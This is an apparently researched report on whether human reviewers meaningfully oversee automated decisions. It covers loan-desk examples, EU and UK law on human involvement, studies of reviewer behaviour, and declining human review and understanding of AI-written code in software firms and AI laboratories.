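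How much choice a system leaves people seems to affect whether they feel a decision is theirs. In Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and software made six, four, two or one of them selectable. People could also reject them all. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was always available, so people with a single option made fewer mistakes than the others. They were also faster. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated their responsibility.

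People with one option felt much less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, which suggests that a reviewer may still feel responsible as long as she has some real choice. In the aircraft experiment, by contrast, the sense of agency fell at every step.

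But the feeling was a poor guide to what people could have done. People with several options felt responsible for the final crash even though nobody could have prevented it. This was understandable, because they couldn't have known that every option would fail. A designer could exploit this by adding useless options to a screen, and Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices. For example, a loan system that let an officer choose only between two refusal letters might preserve her sense of responsibility without giving her any influence over whether the loan was approved.

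Sharing a task with AI can also make people accept more responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which about 1,800 people imagined a two-member team processing bank loans. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused it. People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale with an AI teammate than with a human one. This held even when they imagined being that human. In one experiment, they assigned themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one.

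Nyilasy and colleagues found that people regarded the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and they believe this explains the shift. The researchers did not preregister the experiments by publishing their plan in advance, and participants faced no consequences for accepting blame for an imaginary mistake. The result is still compatible with the drone study. An officer may feel more responsible working with a program than with a colleague, because she thinks a program can't really be to blame, and still feel less responsible if the program leaves her only one button to press.

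### Does weaker authorship make people less careful?

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* describes a fear that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care to prevent mistakes. Reviewers of automated decisions could also become less careful. An officer who feels that a refusal was the computer's decision might not check it, or might keep quiet when something looks odd.

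Pagliari and colleagues give several reasons to take a weaker sense of agency seriously. Studies of brain activity suggest that people with a weaker sense of agency monitor the consequences of their actions less closely. People also seem to pay more attention to events they control, and to remember them better. Drivers using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed. But none of this directly shows that reviewers check a decision less when they feel less like its author. Drivers using cruise control may brake late because they are paying less attention or because their foot is further from the pedal, regardless of how much control they feel they have.

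Some evidence comes from decisions about money. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much to give someone else gave less than those who decided alone. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. Perhaps sharing responsibility made it easier to be selfish. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so those who already wanted to give less may have used it as an excuse. A bank's officers, by contrast, usually can't choose whether to use the credit model.

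The drone study provides slight evidence against a simple link between feeling less responsible and refusing less often. People with a single option felt least responsible, but they refused slightly more often. By one of the paper's two slightly different counts, they rejected their option about 3 per cent of the time, while the others rejected all their options about 1 per cent of the time. However, refusing did not help the drone, so this is only weak evidence about whether people would speak up when an objection could prevent harm.

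An organisation can't assume that strengthening its reviewers' sense of authorship will make them more careful unless this has been tested directly. A direct test would have to change how much a decision feels like the reviewer's own while keeping the information, the workload and the system's accuracy the same. For example, half the officers on a desk could record their own decision before seeing the system's recommendation, while the other half see the same recommendation first. Researchers could then count how many planted errors each group found and how many it reported. Even this test would be imperfect, because deciding first also makes people read the file.

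### Blame without control

Other people may hold a reviewer responsible for a decision whether or not she feels it was hers. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had little control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

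The loan consultants whom Strich and colleagues interviewed risked being held responsible for refusals they didn't control, since customers might reasonably have assumed that the person defending a refusal had some say in it. In Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, people who judged a loan team from the outside put more responsibility on the human when the other member was an AI, which suggests how customers might react.

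Observers may also judge people who supervise automation by a different standard from people who act themselves. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments with 1,811 people on accidents in which some harm was unavoidable. Participants judged ordinary drivers by whether they had minimised the harm, but judged people monitoring self-driving cars by whether they had acted, favouring those who had. A reviewer who rightly left an automated decision alone could therefore be judged unfavourably if the outcome was still harmful.

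People sometimes blame the AI rather than a human, and *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) links this blame to how far they see the AI as having a mind. The wording used to describe software also changed how people assigned responsibility in an experiment by Petersen and Almor, which compared phrases such as "Dr. AI advised" with statements that someone had used an AI system to advise. The effect was stronger among people with little experience of such systems. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), who describe the experiment in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, think that presenting software as an agent may shift responsibility away from developers and organisations and on to the software and its users.

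Faas and colleagues use two conditions common in philosophy to decide whether blame is fair. The person must have caused or contributed to the harm, and must have understood enough about the situation. The officer with 200 applications a day can reject any recommendation, so she contributes to every wrong refusal she approves. Whether she understood enough depends on the file. If it showed plainly that the applicant had closed the credit card the program counted as open, she could have caught the mistake, and some of the blame is fairly hers. If she saw only a score and had two minutes to accept it, most of the blame belongs to the people who designed her job.

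## Does legally required human review work?

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United Kingdom rely on human review to protect people from bad automated decisions, but their rules differ in what they require. Most require a reviewer who can change the decision. Some also require that the reviewer have suitable training, or that the software be something the reviewer can understand. None of the rules covered here explicitly requires a bank to show how many errors its loan officers catch.

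### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted in Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has consented to it. Organisations that use an exception still need safeguards. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that two of the three exceptions explicitly entitle the person to contest the decision with a human being.

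Article 22 covers the loan desk only if its decisions are based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer makes the decision and uses the credit score only as an aid, the article doesn't apply. A bank might therefore try to avoid it by having somebody click "approve". To prevent this, European regulators say human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", a phrase quoted in the Dutch consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). But the same document cites researchers at the Brussels Privacy Hub, who found that the few existing court decisions don't make "meaningful" any easier to define.

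In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by Michalsons. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the account of lenders' behaviour given by the German court that had referred the case, which said that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal.

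The ruling is about how much lenders rely on a score, not how well they understand it. A lender could be drawing strongly on the score whether its officer studies every file and agrees with 99 per cent of the scores or approves them all unread. The ruling classifies the agency's score and sets no standard for what a bank's employees must know. Barot (2024) describes the ruling more broadly in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection regulator CNIL, as finding that the bank employees' intervention was not meaningful.

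Regulators have a simpler case when no human was involved. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Mondaq reports that the authority expected any human review to be effective and able to change the outcome. Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even if the fine stands, it will be of limited help in judging an officer who is free to overrule the system but doesn't understand the file.

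### The British test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, but doesn't define the phrase. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

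The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), goes further in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says reviewers should have the authority to change the decision, and the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They should also consider the data behind the decision. This applies to every decision, so checking an occasional sample isn't enough. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it.

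The officer with 200 applications a day would pass part of this test, because she can reject any recommendation and acts before the letter goes out. But if she looks only at the score, she hasn't considered the data behind it. The guidance comes closer than the Act to requiring real understanding, although a bank could still try to prove it with a training certificate. Asking her to explain a refusal unaided would provide much better evidence.

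If a bank's review fails the test, its decision counts as solely automated, which the UK now allows in most cases that don't involve sensitive data such as health records. The bank must tell the applicant about the decision, and let her respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The bank could therefore have officers handle contested refusals instead of approving every score. An officer with five contested refusals a day would have about an hour and a half for each. But applicants who don't realise that a refusal is wrong, or don't have the energy to fight it, would get no human review.

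The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Giving a reviewer a working "reject" button would meet this standard, even if the reviewer did not understand the information shown to them.

The details may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had promised final guidance for summer 2026, and that a statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect before 2027. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the ICO still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". Organisations appear to need the guidance, since the ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

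### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates human oversight mainly through software design. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include most software that scores people's creditworthiness. Providers must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 still applies when a human makes the final decision.

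But the provider only has to make understanding possible, not ensure that it happens. It could meet the duty with a clear manual, a good explanation screen and a stop button, even if a particular officer never understood a score. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act also places a general duty on organisations to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). This is a duty to make an effort, so a training course might satisfy it even if some officers learned little.

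The literacy duty already applies, but Articles 14 and 26 do not yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU amended the Act, effective 27 July 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. European standards bodies are supposed to use the time to write technical standards. Providers that follow these standards will be presumed to comply, so the standards will largely determine what Article 14 means in practice.

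| Rule | What it requires | What it requires of the reviewer's understanding |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by automated means alone, with exceptions | Nothing explicit |
| SCHUFA ruling | Treats a score as a decision if lenders draw strongly on it | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Software that people can oversee, override and stop | The design must make understanding possible |
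| AI Act, Article 26 | Suitable people in the oversight role | Necessary competence and training |
| UK Act, general rule | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards | Nothing explicit |
| UK regulator's draft guidance | Review of each decision before it takes effect | Training and qualifications to understand the system |
| UK Act, intelligence services | An opportunity to influence the decision | Nothing |

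### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two disputed risk-scoring tools in the United States. In Canada, for example, a human must make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows some high-impact uses of facial recognition if there is "meaningful human review".

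Green explains that rules requiring human review appeal to policymakers because an algorithm supervised by a person seems to provide both consistency and discretion. Judges, social workers and other officials have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual circumstances, and these aims conflict. But the policies rarely cite evidence that human review works, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require.

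He also argues that oversight requirements can make matters worse. An agency can defend an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say. If that person misses an error, the agency and the software's vendor can blame her, which makes her a moral crumple zone. Evidence that reviewers miss errors is not enough to support this part of the argument, because a useless review does extra harm only if the agency would otherwise have faced tougher questions or dropped the algorithm.

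Green proposes a two-stage process called institutional oversight, instead of banning government algorithms or leaving them unsupervised. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Without that evidence, it could not use the algorithm. Second, the agency would have to publish the justification and could go ahead only after public review and approval.

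The proposal would be demanding for a small council, which could hardly run an experiment before buying each piece of software. The evidence might also go out of date whenever the vendor updated the system. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval, although its board or a financial regulator could play a similar role. It would be easier to adopt the principle that an organisation must show its reviewers can do the job before relying on them. A bank could test its reviewers with seeded errors.

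Green's criticism concerns people who judge individual outputs as the algorithm produces them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend adding people who monitor the system's overall results and others who enforce legal and contractual duties. An analyst who tracks weekly refusal rates might notice a faulty data feed that an officer reviewing individual cases would miss, but would not catch an unusual mistake in one applicant's file.

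### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for oversight that reduces risk:

- **Causal power:** the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it.
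- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which also requires that she can keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk.

The conditions show how the same review can fail for different reasons. An officer whose objections the bank always ignores lacks causal power, even if her screen has a "reject" button. One who sees only a score lacks epistemic access. One who has been approving files for seven hours may no longer be able to concentrate, and one whose bonus depends on speed may not want to look for errors. Training would help only the officer who lacked knowledge, and it might not help her if she still couldn't see the file.

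The researchers argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens, and summarise their view as:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

On this account, an officer whose name is on a form is morally responsible only if the bank has also given her the power, knowledge and working conditions to prevent the harm. The account is less useful for finding out whether she has them. The researchers define epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the situation, so if she misses a serious error, it may only become clear afterwards that she didn't know enough. The bank still needs a way to check whether she knows enough before an applicant is harmed.

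The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, is similarly sceptical of formal arrangements. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes several assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of reviewers, though it offers no legal interpretation. One assumption is that a system will pass unusual cases to a human. A welfare system may detect contradictions in someone's income records and still decide the claim, unless its designers have specified when it should refer a case to a human.

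Legal requirements for human review also assume that people with formal authority will feel free to use it. But an officer may be afraid to overrule a score in case it turns out to be right, or may think herself unqualified to question it. Sometimes overseers lack even formal authority. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

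The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default". If reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat and oversee the system as if it ran on its own. For the loan desk, this would mean checking the credit model as strictly as if no officer saw its output. This seems a sensible precaution, but it doesn't resolve Green's doubt about whether people can provide effective oversight.

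The EDPS also defines "meaningful" oversight more strictly than the ICO, requiring that active human involvement improve the quality of decisions. An officer who reads every file carefully but overturns as many correct decisions as incorrect ones could pass the ICO's test and fail this one. The least demanding kind of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is taking over when a system fails. More demanding kinds require a reviewer to detect errors in the system's output, or to detect them well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. A law that requires "effective oversight" without saying which kind it means leaves organisations free to choose the easiest.

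### Reviewers who left the largest errors alone

In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe a 2021 experiment in which they asked 292 ETH Zurich students to predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. They matched the two sources so that the estimates were almost identical, and told the students that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some students had to accept the estimate they received, while others could adjust it.

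When students couldn't adjust the estimate, they chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less when they did.

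This is worrying because review is supposed to catch large errors. But large errors aren't always obvious. Suppose the model predicts an average result for someone with an unremarkable profile who came near the top. Nothing in the profile would warn a student reviewing the estimate that it was badly wrong. With only a short profile to go on, students may have lacked the information to do better. Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on how reliable the system is, how expert the reviewer is, and whether she can see and understand the facts behind a recommendation. The experiment shows that permission to intervene can increase people's trust in a process without improving it.

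Experts can do badly too. Barot describes an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without recommendations from a machine learning system. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both did worse than the system alone. But when the system disagreed with a panel of experts, the clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who didn't.

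Clinicians who were more familiar with such systems followed both correct and incorrect recommendations less often. Familiarity seems to have made them more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, also described by Barot, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts with up to twice as many errors. Legal warnings about automation bias, such as the one in Article 14, address only people who trust the system too much, not those who reject good advice.

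Barot also identifies pressures that training can't remove. People with very little time tend to follow the system to save effort. If an organisation attributes a decision to the algorithm when its officer agrees, but to the officer when she disagrees, agreeing is safer for her. Barot suggests that some people follow advice only because they haven't formed their own view before seeing it, so it may also matter whether a reviewer sees the file or the score first.

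Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic about reviewers than Green. They point to cases where human operators caught automated systems' errors, and to a method that gives people a narrower job. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A person then chooses from the set, unless it has only one answer, in which case the software decides. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set.

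### Cigna's doctors and Allegheny's call workers

The way an organisation sets up the job can make a review meaningless even when the reviewers are highly qualified. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2023, describes the process at a large American health insurer. Cigna's software flagged claims for tests and treatments that the company didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the loan officer's pace of 2.4 minutes per file, this would have taken 12,000 hours.

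Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for certain routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill, and Cigna did not explain in its reply how a doctor could assess a claim in about a second. The timings are strong evidence that the doctors' signatures added little or no medical judgement. They don't show that the refusals were wrong, since many may have applied Cigna's payment rules correctly.

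*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. Green's survey includes documents about this tool as one of his two disputed American examples. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

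The workers changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. They missed some errors, and because the fault was an accident rather than a planned experiment, other differences between the cases may have affected the result. The study still shows that people can make useful corrections to a faulty system in real, high-stakes work.

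Cigna's doctors were well qualified and had the formal power to approve a claim, so a lack of expertise or authority is unlikely to explain the difference. The call workers heard the allegation from the caller and could look up the family's history in county records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit what they knew. They also had to decide what to do about each report, using the score as one consideration, whereas Cigna's doctors received a batch of refusals that needed only a signature. Many of the call workers had done the job before the tool existed, which probably helped them form a view without it.

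The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most. The workers went against wrong scores more often than right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval, which might have discouraged them. A loan officer who speaks to the applicant, opens the file and has time to reach her own conclusion would be in a similar position.

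## Do software teams and AI laboratories understand what they build?

The credit model a loan officer uses is a program, and the bank needs programmers who can explain and change it. AI now writes much of the code in such programs and a programmer approves it, so the programmer, like the loan officer, has become a reviewer.

Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the essential part of a program is the "theory" its programmers hold, by which he meant a kind of working knowledge. Programmers who have it can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, say why the program is written as it is, and work out how to change it when circumstances change. At the bank, such a programmer could point to the lines that handle overtime pay, explain why the bank counts only half of it as income, and see what to change if the bank began lending to freelancers.

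Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. One team had written a good compiler, and another team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The new team had the full program text, extensive documentation and personal advice from the original programmers. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored the compiler's structure, which the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original team's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the accumulated additions had made it ineffective.

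Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone was "strictly impossible" and that a new team would usually do better to solve the problem afresh. His evidence was two cases he knew from his own experience or from people involved. They show that good documentation can fail to pass on understanding, but not that it always fails.

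### Comprehension debt, cognitive debt and epistemic debt

Programmers have used the term "technical debt" since the 1990s for the future cost of shortcuts in code. Since 2025, writers have added "comprehension debt", "cognitive debt" and "epistemic debt" for what builds up when code works but people can't explain it. The meanings of these terms overlap and are not settled. Comprehension debt usually means the gap between the code that developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. Sankaranarayanan uses epistemic debt for much the same gap in his experiment with novices. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of cognitive debt. Kosmyna and colleagues use it in their essay study for a decline in one person's mental engagement, while the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding.

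*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team on Storey's entrepreneurship course that built a software product quickly but got stuck around the eighth week. Simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They also hadn't written down their reasons, a separate problem that Storey calls intent debt. Experienced programmers can have the same trouble. In a talk, Storey quotes Simon Willison, who had AI add whole features to his projects without reviewing the code and found that he "no longer [had] a firm mental model" of them.

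*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other sources, mostly by people who work in software. Many describe gaps in understanding that nobody noticed until someone had to change or explain code that had been working and passing its tests. The review shows what practitioners are worried about, but not how common the problem is. The researchers searched for terms such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they were unlikely to find teams that had no trouble, and many of the sources were responding to one post by Storey.

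A team loses little by not understanding code that it never needs to change or defend. Tavantzis and colleagues allow for this by defining cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its present or future work requires. An organisation would have to know both to measure its debt.

### When the author of a file may not know it

Software teams have established ways to estimate who understands a program. The best known is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. Researchers calculate it from the version history, which records who contributed each line. According to Wheeler, one study found that about two-thirds of 133 popular projects had a truck factor of two or less.

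Every measure of this kind relies on the assumption that people understand the code they wrote. Wheeler accepts that this was workable when a person had to write nearly every line, because it's hard to write complicated code without working out what it should do. People sometimes copied code they didn't understand or forgot code they had written, but these were exceptions. Now a developer can have an AI agent write a file, approve it after a glance and appear in the version history as its author.

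In a hypothetical example, a 400-line file calculates whether an applicant can afford a loan. Ana had AI write 320 of the lines and approved them. Ben wrote the other 80 himself and later spent two days studying the whole file to trace a fault.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Lines credited in the version history | 320 | 80 |
| Share of the file | 80% | 20% |
| Share if the team leaves out AI-written lines | 0% | 100% |
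| Understands the file, if Ana only skimmed the AI's code | No | Yes |
| Understands the file, if Ana studied the AI's code | Yes | Yes |

By the usual measure, the bank should worry most about losing Ana. But if she only skimmed the AI-written code, it should worry more about losing Ben. Leaving out the AI-written lines gives the right answer in that case, but if Ana studied the code, it wrongly counts her as knowing nothing about it. The version history is the same in both cases. Wheeler concludes that no reweighting of the record can fix these measures and that teams must test understanding directly.

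That conclusion is too strong. Ana's record is compatible with both complete understanding and none, but one may be much more likely than the other. A developer who spent three days directing an agent and correcting its work probably knows more about the file than a colleague who never opened it, so a measure that included time and revisions might still be of some use. Testing this would require data on the link between authorship and understanding, and Wheeler presents none.

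He predicts that, among systems that AI largely wrote, those that have a healthy truck factor but are poorly understood will take longer to recover from unfamiliar faults and need more attempts to fix them. If the truck factor still predicts recovery as well as it used to, his argument fails. Nobody can test this yet, because there is no measure of how well a whole team understands a whole system.

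### A company that doubled its output

If being the author of code is weaker evidence of understanding it than it used to be, it matters more whether people read the code before approving it. Developers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it becomes part of the program. These reviews catch mistakes and spread knowledge of the code through the team.

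*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. Output per active developer roughly doubled, from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

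| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers' workload grew, so laziness alone does not explain why they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical pull request also nearly doubled in length.

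After allowing for the size of the change, its author and the month, He and colleagues found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled requests also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and AI-written changes showed no sign of needing more follow-up fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as failures in service and code that is hard to maintain. Wheeler, however, cites a survey of thousands of developers' activity by the firm Faros AI, which found three times as many incidents per pull request. One careful study of a single company doesn't settle which pattern is more common, especially as this company had unlimited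 AI budgets and many new projects.

He and his colleagues did not test anyone's understanding. A developer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, and one who directed an AI agent may know the result well even if no colleague reviewed it. But review was one of the main ways for a second person to get to know the code, and a third of changes now went through without it. The company's target counted completed pull requests, so it did not measure whether anyone had reviewed them.

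Public projects show similar gaps. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's code. AI agents also wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of completed pull requests by a person working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Project maintainers may have read some of these changes without leaving a review or comment.

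### Fewer comments per line in public AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for the same strain in projects that build AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, they propose that independent auditors question AI researchers about their work. To support this proposal, they analysed 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

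Among 337 regular contributors, the median number of lines of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 to 17,700. It tripled among those whose work carried traces of AI, such as a tool's automatic signature, and more than doubled among the rest, perhaps because many AI tools leave no traces. By the last quarter, 17 per cent of pull requests had detectable AI involvement, a figure that Bodkin and colleagues treat as a minimum.

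People kept reviewing about 80 per cent of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more regular contributors. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit huge numbers of changes, people reviewed about half of the pull requests in early 2024 and only 20 per cent in June 2026, though the fall was smaller in repositories that were active throughout.

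Bodkin and colleagues' main measure of attention is:

comment rate = comments that people other than the author attached to lines of code ÷ thousands of lines changed

They calculated the comment rate only for completed pull requests that a person had reviewed, and reported the 42 high-volume accounts separately. For everyone else, the rate was 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026 it had dropped by more than half, to 1.82 for pull requests without traces of AI and 1.44 for those with them. The rate can fall because reviewers pay less attention or because changes get longer, and the paper's monthly figures make it possible to separate the two.

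| Reviewed pull requests | Lines changed, on average | Comments per pull request | Comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no trace of AI | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, traces of AI | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, so most of the decline came from changes getting longer. That could still be a problem, since there is more code to understand and people are saying less about it. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which may need no discussion. If AI reviewers now point out the trivial mistakes, people also have less reason to comment.

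Comments are an indirect sign of understanding. A reviewer can leave ten remarks about naming and spacing without grasping what the code does, and developers may discuss a difficult change in a meeting instead of in written comments. The measure also covers only reviewers, so it doesn't show whether the author could explain the change. Bodkin and colleagues say that a falling comment rate doesn't prove poor understanding and a steady one doesn't prove good understanding, and they recommend using such figures only to decide where to look more closely.

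### What AI laboratories say about themselves

Public repositories may differ a great deal from the private work of the leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues collected some figures from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave a figure of 80 per cent in an interview, and Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code and engineers approved it.

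These percentages are self-reported by companies that sell AI coding tools, and the companies may not all count code in the same way. The percentages are also a poor measure of understanding, because they would be the same whether an engineer studied every line that AI wrote or approved code in a language she can't read.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026. On its scale, AI leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the results. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often people intervene in AI agents' work, but these don't show whether people intervened because they understood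 the code or merely because it crashed. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading laboratory publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what AI produces.

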